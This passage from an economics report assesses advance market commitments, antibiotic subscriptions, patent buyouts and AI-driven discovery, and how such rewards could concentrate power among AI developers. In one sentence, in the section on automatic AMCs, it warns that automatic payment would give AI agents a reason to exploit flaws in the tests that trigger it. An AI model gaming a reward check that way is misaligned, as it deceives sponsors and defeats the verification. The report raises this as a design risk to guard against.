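| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $3.50 | $225 million each |
| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $3.50 | $135 million each |
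| 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

Purchases through the AMC rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019. By then, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. More than 184 million children had received it by the end of 2018, and Gavi projected 225 million by the end of 2019. Gavi (2020) reports that coverage in the eligible countries reached 48%, compared with a world average of 47%. That is unusual, since complex vaccines normally reach poor countries 10 to 15 years after rich ones. Gavi estimated that the vaccinations would prevent more than 700,000 deaths by the end of 2020.

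The $1.5 billion fund was only part of the cost. In 2019 Gavi spent $448 million on the vaccine, of which $74 million came from the AMC and the rest from Gavi's general budget. At about $3 a dose, the 1.65 billion doses that GSK and Pfizer had agreed to supply would cost roughly $5 billion before any top-up. The AMC operated alongside Gavi, a large buyer willing to keep paying for years. If a sponsor copied the top-up without such a buyer, poor countries might be unable to afford even the capped price.

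### Would the vaccine have spread as fast anyway?

To estimate the AMC's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but rotavirus had no AMC. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide. The pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster. If it had spread at the slower pace of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

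The comparison covers only two vaccines, so any other difference between them could explain some of the gap. Kremer and colleagues considered five other vaccines and rejected each for sensible reasons, for example because one was given to older children. Their measure also makes a vaccine look fast if richer countries are slow to adopt it. All three researchers belonged to the group of economists that helped to design the AMC, so they had a stake in the result.

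Gavi's own evaluations also suggest that the AMC raised coverage, but more cautiously. An earlier one, *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, found that coverage was three to four times that of the rotavirus and Hib vaccines at the same stage. It also listed other causes, including a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO) before the AMC began, and concluded that the result could not be attributed to the AMC alone. The final evaluation, which Gavi commissioned after the AMC closed in 2020, found that the AMC had probably raised coverage, though demand might have been high without it because the disease was so common.

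Supply still fell short in the early years because Gavi's initial demand forecasts were too low, and GSK and Pfizer built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. A shortage of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. About 26 million children were born without access to it as a result, according to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Kremer and colleagues reply that shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were worse.

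Most of the children who missed out lived in countries that had not adopted the vaccine. India, by far the largest eligible country, did not start until 2017, and then in only five states. Countries had to contribute about 20 cents a dose, and nobody knows whether this charge deterred India. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping it would have been worthwhile if that had increased vaccinations by just 5%, even if the donors had good alternative uses for the money. A full programme in India would have increased vaccinations by 53%.

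### Why it tested factories more than research

A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it did not cover all the strains common in poor countries. Two vaccines that did, one from GSK and one from Wyeth (which Pfizer bought in 2009), were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, so the AMC can't have prompted the research behind them. GSK launched its vaccine in Europe in 2009, the year the AMC began, and both vaccines passed the WHO's quality review in 2010.

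Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the AMC had sped up the development of new vaccines. The AMC did encourage companies to package their vaccines in multi-dose vials, which lowered the cost per dose and helped expand supply. The Serum Institute's vaccine may be the best candidate for new research prompted by the AMC, but it had also received substantial grants and did not pass the WHO's review until December 2019.

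The choice of a nearly finished vaccine was partly political. A politician who backs an AMC for a distant goal may have left office before it pays out, if it ever does. Companies with a product close to market also have more reason to lobby for an AMC than companies with an early idea. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, so that some deliver quick results while others encourage long-term research.

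An AMC for a product still in early research would need a different design from the pneumococcal AMC. The top-up would have to pay for research as well as factories, and the sponsors might need to promise most of the fund to the first successful company. The pneumococcal AMC split its fund among several suppliers, which encourages competition on price but leaves less for the company that takes the initial risk.

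The small payment from each country would also matter more, because it is hard to describe a good product many years before it exists, and circumstances can change. Kremer and colleagues imagine a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The vaccine might meet every technical condition in the contract, but no country would pay even a few cents for it, so the sponsors would keep their money.

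### Did two large companies get too much?

GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute received 5%, and one of its executives had predicted years earlier that there would be "maybe a few crumbs left for us". MSF argues that GSK and Pfizer got more than they needed, because the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs to negotiate a good price. The two companies later cut their prices by only about 15%. The AMC also did nothing to help manufacturers in developing countries learn how to make the vaccine.

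Kremer and colleagues reply that the sponsors had to offer enough to persuade the companies to take part, which could be well above manufacturing costs. The companies had to build factories, and they may have feared that a low price for poor countries would lead richer ones to demand discounts. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose outside the AMC, and the US government was paying $137.

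They mainly argue that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much, because too low a price may leave children without the vaccine, while too high a price wastes money. They compare the actual price of $3.50 with $2.00. If donors could have spent the savings elsewhere at $1,638 per year of healthy life, the lower price would have been better only if the risk of the companies refusing it was below 1.5%.

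That result depends heavily on what else the money could have bought. If another health programme could save a year of healthy life for $150, the lower price would have been worth a risk of up to 25%. A cost of $150 isn't implausible, since the pneumococcal vaccine itself cost an estimated $83 per year of healthy life.

Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50. Both companies took part even though one probably had much higher costs, and both continued to supply the vaccine when the price fell to about $3. On 1.65 billion doses, every 50 cents off the price saves $825 million. MSF is therefore probably right that the sponsors overpaid, but the sponsors could not have known by how much when they set the price. They also paid far less than other buyers did.

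MSF's argument about competition is stronger. Gavi's final evaluation found the AMC "relatively ineffective" at driving down prices, because its designers had expected a new supplier to arrive much earlier. When the Serum Institute finally entered the market, it charged $2.00. The price matters most to countries that become too rich for Gavi's help. Those that Gavi supported in 2003 can still buy at the AMC price but must pay all of it themselves. The AMC never covered many other middle-income countries.

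### Buying COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 governments used advance purchases on a far larger scale. The US government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it. This was a pull incentive, but it lacked part of an AMC's market test, because the government had to pay for the doses whether or not people wanted them. That arrangement made sense in an emergency, when the main danger was having too few doses.

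Gavi and its partners set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the world, with an advance market commitment (AMC) for 92 lower-income countries. By the end of 2021, COVAX had supplied close to 1 billion doses, according to the evaluation group 3ie. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) reports that COVAX eventually delivered almost 1.8 billion doses to the AMC countries and supplied 74% of all doses in the poorest ones. By the end of 2023, 57% of people in the 92 countries had completed their first course of vaccination, but in the poorest countries only 36% had received a dose.

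Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers first. Nunes (2025), in *I Think From the Beginning the Ambitions Were Compromised*, also blames funding shortfalls and patent rules that limited who could make the vaccines. An advance market commitment helps when companies aren't willing to make enough of something for poor countries. It can't do much when factories are already full and richer customers have ordered first. To avoid this, the sponsors would have needed to reserve capacity early or pay for new factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked.

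By 2022 supply was plentiful, demand was falling, and some countries lacked the staff and equipment to give people the doses they had, so COVAX renegotiated its orders to avoid waste. RTI International warns that manufacturers may remember this when an international buyer makes promises in the next pandemic. A true AMC would not have had to break such a promise, because it pays only for doses that countries choose to buy, but it would have left manufacturers with more of the risk.

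Direct help with vaccination also mattered. In 34 countries where fewer than 10% of people had been vaccinated, COVAX's partners provided extra staff, funding and advice. Coverage there rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023, though some of that increase would presumably have happened anyway.

### Carbon removal and antibiotics

Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier in 2022 with $925 million to buy carbon removal by 2030. Taking carbon dioxide out of the air benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so hardly anyone has a reason to pay for it. Frontier describes itself as an advance market commitment, but it negotiates with individual companies instead of offering the same top-up to all of them. In 2023 it agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tons by 2030, or about $470 a ton. Charm turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground.

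Frontier has to measure whether carbon removal works, because nobody uses a ton of removed carbon the way a patient uses a vaccine, so users can't reveal its quality. Measurement is fairly easy for Charm, which can weigh its oil. It is harder for Lithos, which has a $57 million contract with Frontier and spreads crushed rock on farmland to absorb carbon dioxide. Many of Frontier's large contracts run to around 2030, so it is too early to say whether they will make carbon removal cheap.

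Doctors try to keep new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, but a top-up on each sale would encourage companies to promote overuse. In 2022 the National Health Service in England therefore began paying an annual fee of up to £10 million for each of two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam, regardless of how much doctors prescribed. The government later opened a similar scheme across the UK, with fees of up to £20 million a year.

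Patients can get these drugs when they need them, and the companies gain nothing by selling more. But both antibiotics were already on the market, so, as with the pneumococcal vaccine, the first contracts did not test whether the fees lead to new research. A fee of £10 million a year for ten years comes to about $130 million, less than a fifth of the $708 million that Mulcahy and colleagues estimated as the median cost of developing a drug. Other countries would have to offer similar contracts before a company could count on recovering its costs. The UK's fees also don't pay for access in poor countries, where resistant infections are often more common.

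### An automatic AMC for AI discoveries

Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic advance market commitments that would pay AI systems for validated discoveries about neglected diseases. They expect AI agents to need smart contracts, which are computer programs that carry out an agreement once its conditions are met. Standing offers to pay for such discoveries could attract AI developers to diseases they would otherwise ignore. The developers' systems could continually check whether a new idea had made any offer worth pursuing.

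Payment is the easy part to automate, and the pneumococcal AMC nearly did so without any AI. Its sponsors described in detail the vaccine they wanted, including the strains it had to cover and how it should be packaged. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine qualified. The committee approved Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August 2010, one day after it passed the WHO's quality review. It could move so quickly because years of clinical trials and the WHO's experts had already settled the hard questions.

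The sponsor would first have to decide what counts as an AI-made discovery. Testing whether a molecule kills a parasite in a laboratory dish is quick, but the trials that follow can take a decade. If the sponsor pays in full after the laboratory test, it will get many molecules but perhaps no medicines. If it waits to pay until countries buy a finished drug, a payment of $100 million in ten years is worth only $42 million today to an AI developer that discounts future money at 9% a year.

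The sponsor could split the money between early payments and the top-up. If it paid $5 million for each molecule that passed an independent laboratory test and, as in the earlier examples, one molecule in ten became a drug, it would spend $50 million on ten molecules. It could keep the remaining $1.55 billion of its fund for the top-up, a little over $19 for each of 80 million users. If all ten molecules failed in trials, the sponsor would lose $50 million, whereas under an ordinary AMC it would lose nothing. But the AI developer would get some of its money years earlier.

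The standard for the finished drug would need to cover much more than whether it works. A malaria drug that patients must take for two weeks, or keep in a refrigerator, may be of little use in a remote village. The sponsor would have to say how much better the drug must be than existing treatments, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that this bar rises as those treatments improve. The trials would also have to include the kinds of people who will take the drug, and recruiting them is often hard in communities that distrust researchers or live far from a trial site.

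Someone other than the AI developer should run the tests, because an automatic payment would give AI agents a direct reason to exploit any flaws in the tests. The sponsor could keep some details of the tests secret until the molecules arrive and have a second laboratory repeat each result. For the finished drug, a small payment from each country would again provide a check that is hard to fake, unless the company secretly refunds it.

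An AMC also pays the company that supplies a product, which may not be the one that discovered it. If an AI system conceived the molecule alone, there may be no valid patent. A rival could then copy the drug after the trials, meet the same standard and collect the top-up too. If the rival took half of the 80 million users, the original company would earn $0.8 billion instead of $1.6 billion. The contract would have to prevent this, for example by reserving the top-up for the company that paid for the trials and giving the AI developer a fixed share.

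An advance market commitment (AMC) should not let the original company keep the drug scarce. The sponsor could cap the price, as the pneumococcal AMC did, and require the company to commit to a certain level of supply. MSF's experience with GSK and Pfizer suggests that the sponsor should also require the company to teach other manufacturers how to make the drug once the fund has paid out. The lack of a patent would then be an advantage, because those manufacturers could sell the drug without anyone's permission.

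## Could governments buy patents and release them?

Governments could buy patents and release them, using an auction to estimate roughly how much to pay. Unlike an advance market commitment (AMC), a buyout doesn't require them to describe the invention beforehand, so it could reward a discovery that nobody foresaw. But governments have rarely tried buyouts, and the most famous purchase did not involve a patent. An auction might work well for an AI-designed drug that has already passed its trials, but it would be easy to exploit if AI developers offered thousands of patents.

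### How an auction would set the price

Once an invention exists, other companies in the industry usually have some idea of what it could earn. Kremer proposed in 1998 that the government use an auction to find out what they know. It would work like this:

1. An owner who wants to sell a patent puts it up for auction and covers the administrative costs.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
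3. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value. It multiplies this by a markup, which reflects how much more a typical invention is worth to society than to its owner, and offers the owner the result.
4. The owner accepts the money or keeps the patent.
5. If the owner accepts, the government usually releases the patent for everyone to use. It picks a few patents at random and sells them to the highest bidder instead, at the price of the second-highest bid.

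The random sales give companies a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth. If the government released every patent, companies could bid any amount without ever having to pay. If it sells one patent in ten, a company risks overpaying if it bids too much and missing a bargain if it bids too little. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so a company's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. It therefore has no reason to bid less than it thinks the patent is worth.

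Kremer suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, so that one or two extreme bids can't distort it. Suppose past auctions show that patents are typically worth 1.25 times the third-highest bid. If the third-highest bid for a drug patent is $1.28 billion, the government estimates the patent's private value at $1.6 billion. It then applies a markup of two and offers $3.2 billion.

The markup also helps when owners know more about their patents than bidders do, which could otherwise make the auction fail. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $1.0 billion and $2.2 billion, with every value equally likely. Without a markup, the owner would sell only if the patent was worth less than the offer, so the winning bidder would usually overpay. Companies would therefore lower their bids, all the way to $1.0 billion, and hardly any owner would sell. With a markup of two, companies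 can safely bid the average of $1.6 billion, because the government's $3.2 billion offer would persuade every owner to sell. A markup of about 1.4 would be enough in this example, but some real patents have a small chance of being extremely valuable, and their owners might still refuse.

### Is the markup worth paying?

The drug in the running example costs $1.0 billion to develop and is worth $3.2 billion to society when it sells at cost. If each tax dollar costs society an extra 30 cents, society's net gain from a buyout, in billions of dollars, is

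3.2 − 1.0 − 0.3 × payment.

| | Paid by taxpayers | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Nothing | $1.40 billion |
| Buyout at the patent's private value | $1.6 billion | $1.72 billion |
| Break-even buyout | About $2.67 billion | $1.40 billion |
| Buyout with a markup of two | $3.2 billion | $1.24 billion |

These figures leave out the random sales. If the government sold one patent in ten, the average net gain would fall to $1.69 billion for the smaller buyout and $1.21 billion for the larger one. The government would recover $1.6 billion from each sale, but the drug would stay at its patent price of $60.

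For a drug that a company would have developed anyway, the markup makes the buyout worse than leaving the patent in place. Kremer does not subtract any tax cost, and cites the economist Louis Kaplow's argument that funders should not do so. Without that subtraction, both buyouts would yield $2.2 billion.

The markup can still benefit society if it leads to drugs that companies would otherwise not develop. If a drug of the same value costs $2.0 billion to develop, no company will attempt it for a patent worth $1.6 billion. A company will develop it for a $3.2 billion buyout, and society then gains $0.24 billion after the tax cost. Compared with patents alone, the doubled payment loses society $0.16 billion on each cheaper drug and gains it $0.24 billion on each expensive one, so there is a net gain if the payment leads to more than two expensive drugs for every three cheaper ones.

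Kremer gives two further reasons to pay generously. New drugs help other researchers, and a buyout discourages companies from developing near-copies just to take part of a rival's profits. He guesses from a study of imitation that such duplication absorbs a quarter of research spending. Allowing for this, he calculates that original research may return 3.33 times as much to society as to the company that pays for it, so a markup of two would be cautious.

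### Bribes and related patents

An owner has a reason to bribe bidders. Suppose the government pays twice the third-highest bid, and the owner persuades three companies to bid $2.4 billion each for a patent worth $1.6 billion. The government's payment rises from $3.2 billion to $4.8 billion. The winner has a one-in-ten chance of having to buy the patent for $0.8 billion more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $80 million. The owner can easily cover that from the extra $1.6 billion.

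Using the third-highest bid at least forces the owner to bribe three companies instead of one. Kremer would also reward whistle-blowers, make bidders disclose any ties to the owner and stop owners from buying their patents back. If the government believed the patent was worth $1.6 billion, it could buy the patent for slightly more than that and make a suspicious bidder pay the full $2.4 billion. It could also cap the payment at the drug's officially estimated value to each user, multiplied by the number of people who use it after its release.

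Kremer thinks a little collusion would be tolerable because patents already reward inventors so badly. But with the 30-cent tax cost, a payment of $4.8 billion would cut the drug's net gain to $0.76 billion, just over half what society gets under the patent.

Buying one patent can also change the value of another. Kremer's example is the antidepressant Prozac and its rival Zoloft. If companies expected the government to release Zoloft's patent, they would bid less for Prozac's, since its owner would soon face a cheap competitor. These lower bids would weaken the incentive to invent the first drug. Kremer would therefore let the owner of an unsold patent link it to a newer one. A single random draw would decide whether the government released both patents or sold both to their top bidders. Companies could bid for Prozac as if Zoloft would stay under patent, because they would have to pay only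 in that case. The government would not need to judge whether two drugs were substitutes, since linking unrelated patents does no harm.

The government may pay for the same value twice when patents are useful mainly in combination. Suppose two patents cover the drug, and each is worth $0.16 billion alone but the pair is worth $1.6 billion. Once one is free, the other is worth $1.44 billion. Bidders who expect the government to release both will therefore offer about $1.44 billion for each. With a markup of two, the government would pay $5.76 billion for a drug worth $3.2 billion, and inventors would have good reason to split their inventions into several patents.

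Kremer's remedy is to buy such patents only as a set. The bids would help identify which patents belong together, because companies would offer more for the set than for the patents separately. He recommended starting with drugs, partly because one patent often protects the whole product, bidders can read the trial results, and many companies can make most drugs once the patent is gone. He suggested that a private foundation try a few buyouts before any government did so on a large scale.

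### Photography and the cotton gin

When France bought the daguerreotype in 1839, it bought a secret rather than a patent. Kremer presents the purchase as a patent buyout, but Khan searched nineteenth-century patent records and found that Louis Daguerre never held a French patent.

Daguerre had offered his instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs or to at least 100 subscribers for 1,000 francs each, but had found no takers. François Arago, a politician and scientist, then lobbied the government to buy them and also helped examine the invention on its behalf. The state granted annual pensions of 6,000 francs to Daguerre and 4,000 francs to Isidore Niépce, whose late father had been Daguerre's partner.

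Daguerre told the legislature that he could not patent the process, but Khan points out that Daguerre took out an English patent through an agent. In March 1840 he offered to sell it to the British government, which turned him down the next day. PCCA's *Louis Jacques Mandé Daguerre*, from an online archive of writing on photography, explains more charitably that Arago and Daguerre thought a patent would be hard to defend because the tools and materials were so easy to get. Khan still has a point about the politics, since the price France paid resulted from lobbying by a friend of Daguerre.

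The daguerreotype spread fast. Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages, and other inventors were soon improving the lenses and the chemistry. Free access probably helped, but we don't know how fast the process would have spread without it. William Fox Talbot's rival approach, which made prints from negatives, eventually replaced the daguerreotype, although Talbot had patented his version and charged for it. Kremer worries that people may have adopted the daguerreotype too widely because it was free.

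South Carolina's purchase of rights to the cotton gin did involve a patent. Eli Whitney and his business partner had struggled to enforce it because planters built their own machines and local juries sided with them. In December 1801 the partners asked the state for $100,000 and settled for $50,000, with $20,000 due immediately. According to Olmsted's *Memoir of Eli Whitney, Esq.*, Whitney wrote to a friend that this was "but a song" compared with the gin's value, but that it would at least pay their debts.

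The state then annulled the contract, withheld the remaining $30,000 and sued to get its first payment back. It said it doubted the patent's validity and that the sellers had not met all their obligations. Kremer calls these pretexts flimsy and notes that the legislature reversed the decision in 1804. North Carolina and Tennessee treated Whitney better. They taxed each saw in the planters' gins for several years and passed the money on to him, so the planters who used the invention paid for it, and Whitney's income rose with their number.

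These two cases suggest that governments can overpay or underpay for patents. Daguerre's friends in government may have helped him get a generous deal, while Whitney had to accept a low price and then fight to receive it. Under Kremer's auction, bids would determine the price instead of politicians, but this would not have helped Whitney. Juries ignored his patent, and companies would have bid little for a right they could not enforce. The Bell settlement provides much better evidence on how making patents free affects later research, although the US government forced Bell to license its patents and did not buy them.

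### Buying the use of a drug

A government can also pay for unlimited use of a drug and leave the patent with its owner. Australia did this in 2016 for new antivirals that cure hepatitis C, a viral infection that damages the liver. Scott, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the cost-effectiveness of Australia's risk-sharing agreement*, put the government's commitment at A$1.2 billion over five years. The exact terms are confidential, and Health Policy Watch's *Netflix Pricing Model Eases Australians Access To Expensive Hepatitis C Drugs* gives a lower figure of about US$766 million. The article also reports that the deal cut the cost per patient by roughly 85%.

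The deal capped annual spending but not the number of patients. Dore (2019) explains in *Australia's universal access strategy* that all adults with chronic hepatitis C were eligible, regardless of liver health or drug and alcohol use. Patients paid between A$7 and A$37 a month. Since treating another patient added nothing to the capped bill, the government had a strong incentive to find more patients.

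Louisiana made a similar five-year deal in July 2019 with a subsidiary of Gilead, the company that developed the drug. The deal covered prisoners and people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. By June 2022, more than 11,100 people had received the drug, according to the Louisiana Department of Health's *Over 11,000 Louisiana residents have accessed hepatitis C life-saving medication* (2022).

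*Spending to Save* (Callison, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compared Medicaid patients who had hepatitis C with others who had diabetes or HIV. It found that treatments tripled and new hepatitis C diagnoses fell by 23%. The state spent an extra $37 million on antivirals and saved $266 million over five years. *Subscriptions to Prescriptions* (Flynn, Lemont and Willage, 2025) used different methods and also concluded that the programme more than paid for itself, with fewer deaths and liver transplants. However, it found that detection of the disease rose, while *Spending to Save* found that new diagnoses fell. Both could be true if more testing first revealed old infections and treatment then prevented new ones.

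A fixed price isn't enough by itself, however. Washington State had a similar deal, but *Hepatitis C Elimination via Subscription-Based Payment Models* (2025) found that fewer patients there started treatment after the first six months. The paper suggests looking at how well each programme reached patients and whether doctors changed their habits.

These deals removed most of the deadweight loss for the people they covered, and no one had to estimate what the patents were worth. They did not help patients elsewhere, and other companies still could not make the drugs. They also do not show whether such payments lead to new drugs, because these drugs already existed. In a discussion published by Brookings (2019), one speaker said the designers of the US plan behind the idea wanted a voluntary deal because ignoring the patents would put future cures at risk.

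In June 2026, US Senate Finance Committee Democrats (2026) asked for ideas on lowering drug prices and suggested a subscription for widely used drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs that treat obesity and diabetes. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wants the government to authorise generic versions of two of these drugs under a law that lets it use patents without the owner's consent. Unlike in Kremer's auction, the owners could not refuse, but they could claim compensation in court. Of these recent proposals, the one by KEI (2026), which campaigns for access to medicines, comes closest to a true buyout. It includes buying out a drug's technology as well as its intellectual property, which could matter when competitors lack the know-how to make the drug.

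A country that buys a patent and releases it worldwide also pays for users in other countries. *The Political Economy of Patent Buyouts*, in the RAND Journal of Economics, examines the conflict this creates between countries that pay and countries that benefit without contributing equally. Suppose half of the drug's 80 million potential users live abroad, and a government buys the patent from a foreign company for $1.6 billion. Its own users gain $1.2 billion compared with paying the patent price, but the purchase costs the country $2.08 billion, including the harm from taxes. The country would do better to release the patent only at home or split the cost with other countries.

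### What if AI developers sell patents by the thousand?

Kremer designed the auction with drugs in mind, and companies usually bring those to market one at a time. An AI system could draft many patents around a single product. Suppose a developer splits the drug into 20 patents, all of which are needed to make it. Whoever owns one patent can still charge the monopoly price if the other 19 are free, so each patent attracts bids of $1.6 billion. With a markup of two, the government would pay $64 billion to buy them separately.

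Buying the patents as a set would bring the payment back to $3.2 billion, but the government would have to know which patents belong together. Kremer's test compares bids for different combinations of patents, and 20 patents can be combined in more than a million ways. For a drug, the government could insist on buying every patent that covers the approved product. That rule would be much harder to apply to a software method that thousands of products use in different combinations.

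The auction also needs bidders who know what they are bidding on. Suppose it costs a company $200,000 to study a patent, five equally matched companies bid, and the government sells one patent in ten. Each company has a one-in-fifty chance of buying the patent, so it must expect a $10 million profit from winning to justify the study. That is plausible for a drug worth $1.6 billion but impossible for a software patent worth $2 million. AI could make these studies much cheaper. The government could also sell more patents, but then it would release fewer.

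The companies best able to judge an AI-made algorithm or material may be other AI developers. If there are five of them and one is selling, only four are left to bid. Using the third-highest bid then gives little protection, because three of them can agree to bid high. They might do this without bribes if each expects the same favour when it sells its own patents. They might also bid low to keep money from a competitor, and they would lose little by doing so because the chance of a sale is only one in ten. The owner could refuse a poor offer, but then the invention would stay under patent. An approved drug should attract a wider range of bidders. Kremer notes that 14 companies made the oral form of the asthma drug albuterol.

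For inventions with too few bidders, Kremer suggests that the government pay for each unit sold after the release, at a rate based on its estimate of what users gain. Alberto Galasso and colleagues, in *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* (2014), also study payments that depend on how a product sells. They allow for inventors who inflate their sales to get more money, and find that a buyout can still be worthwhile in many cases. But a patented AI-made material may have no sales for years.

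Some developers might file patents only to sell them to the government. Kremer warns that if rewards depended on sales, General Motors could attach a useless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and claim a reward for it. An auction should prevent this, since nobody would want to bid for the metal. But bidders make mistakes. If a developer submits 10,000 worthless patents and bidders value 2% of them at $5 million each, a government that pays twice the bids would give the developer $2 billion. Charging $200,000 for each auction would remove the profit, but it would also keep out honest inventors whose patents were worth less than $100,000.

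A fee does not help with patents that are valuable only because they block others. Suppose an AI system predicts the next improvement to a manufacturer's product and patents it before the manufacturer can. If a licence is worth $50 million to the manufacturer, bidders will offer about $50 million for the patent. With a markup that doubles the bid, the government would then pay $100 million to release an improvement the manufacturer would have made anyway. The markup is based on the assumption that an invention is worth more to society than to its owner, but this kind of patent is worth less.

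The government could avoid most of these problems by buying patents only on drugs that have passed their trials. A developer can't produce those by the thousand, because each one costs about $700 million to validate. Patents on AI-designed drugs may still be invalid if no person conceived the molecule. If bidders think there is an even chance that a court would strike down a patent otherwise worth $1.6 billion, they will offer $0.8 billion. A markup of two brings the payment back to $1.6 billion, which would still cover a development cost of $1.0 billion.

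If there is no patent, the government could auction the roughly five years of protection that US law gives any new drug. In the earlier example of an AI-designed drug, those years were worth about $670 million, slightly less than the $720 million the developer needed. With a markup of two, the government would pay $1.34 billion, and generic manufacturers could start selling the drug immediately. The government could make the payment conditional on an explanation of how to make the drug, as France did with Daguerre's invention.

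## Which mechanism best limits concentrated power?

An inducement prize with an open licence condition best limits concentrated power, as long as the sponsor pays little more than the discovery cost. Everyone can then use the discovery, and the AI developer doesn't grow much richer from it. But no way of paying for discoveries removes a developer's lead in AI systems and computing power, and prizes give power to the officials who award them.

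### Four sources of power

A developer can gain power from the money its discoveries earn, from control over who uses them, and from control of the AI systems and computing power that will make the next ones. The remaining source of power is control of the body that decides which discoveries to reward and how much to pay.

| Mechanism | Money from rewards | Control over use | AI systems and computing power | Who decides the reward |
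|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Large if demand is strong | The owner has it for up to 20 years | The owner's control grows if the patent covers an AI method | Buyers, under rules that patent offices and courts apply |
| Inducement prize | The sponsor can keep it close to cost | Ends only with an open licence condition | No direct effect | The sponsor and its judges |
| AMC | No more than the sponsor's fund and the capped price allow | The supplier keeps it, but at a capped price | No direct effect | The sponsor sets the terms, then buyers choose |
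| Patent buyout | Can be much larger than under a patent | Ends | No direct effect, unless the patent covers an AI method | Bidders, and the officials who run the auction |

Only money beyond the developer's costs adds to its power. The AI-designed drug from earlier needs a reward of $720 million to break even, so a patent worth $1.6 billion leaves a profit of $880 million. If a government buys that patent for twice its private value, the profit rises to $2.48 billion. The developer would need the profits from 12 patents to pay for another $10 billion AI system, but the profits from four buyouts would almost be enough. A prize of $720 million would leave no profit, and neither would an AMC that paid a top-up of $9 for each of 80 million users.

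A buyout lets any company make the drug or build on it, but it can make the developer much richer than the patent would have. The government could offer a smaller markup, but then the owners of the most valuable patents might refuse to sell. An advance market commitment (AMC) makes the drug cheap, but the supplier can still stop other companies from making it or building on it unless the contract requires licences.

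If an AI system finds a cheaper way to train AI systems, whoever controls that method has an advantage in making the next discovery. A patent would let the developer keep rivals from using the method for 20 years, and a patent buyout would let anyone use it. But the developer would probably keep it secret instead, since rivals can't see how it trains its models. A method that cut the cost of a $10 billion system by 10% would save the developer $1 billion each time it built one, so a $20 million prize wouldn't persuade it to publish.

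### Where the prize money goes

Any mathematician can use OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof for free, but the model that found it was unreleased. An open licence on the proof would not have given anyone access to the model. If a prize pays more than the discovery cost to make, the profit goes to whoever had the best AI system and enough computing power to run it.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how such an advantage can build on itself. Computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power. Prize money could feed the same cycle, depending on how the sponsor divides it.

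Suppose one developer has $6 billion of computing power, its only rival has $4 billion, and together they make $10 billion of profit from prizes and spend it all on more computing power. If they split the profit in proportion to their computing power, they end up with $12 billion and $8 billion, and the leader still has 60%. But if only the first to finish gets paid, the leader might win 80% of the money. It would then have $14 billion to its rival's $6 billion, or 70%. If the prizes only covered costs, neither developer would have any profit to reinvest.

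### How concentrated is the AI industry?

The Information reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. That comparison excludes Google, which competes with both. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

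Anthropic raised even more from investors in its initial public offering, which brought in $107 billion, including a private placement. That would pay for 33 buyouts of the drug at $3.2 billion each. Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that access to so much capital is itself a barrier to competitors. Governments therefore can't stop a leading developer from growing just by paying it less for discoveries.

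The stock market may reward discoveries directly. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week, which Pejic attributes partly to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. The other reason was that the shares joined a major index, so it's hard to know how much the discovery added to the price.

Computing power belongs to a different group of companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Some of the companies they rent from also compete with them.

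Other measures make the industry look much less concentrated. US competition authorities use an index that adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, ten equal companies score 1,000, and the authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a score of about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models and 1,410 for cloud computing. But some of the industry's supplier markets score far higher, including 8,100 for the advanced packaging that turns chips and memory into a working AI processor.

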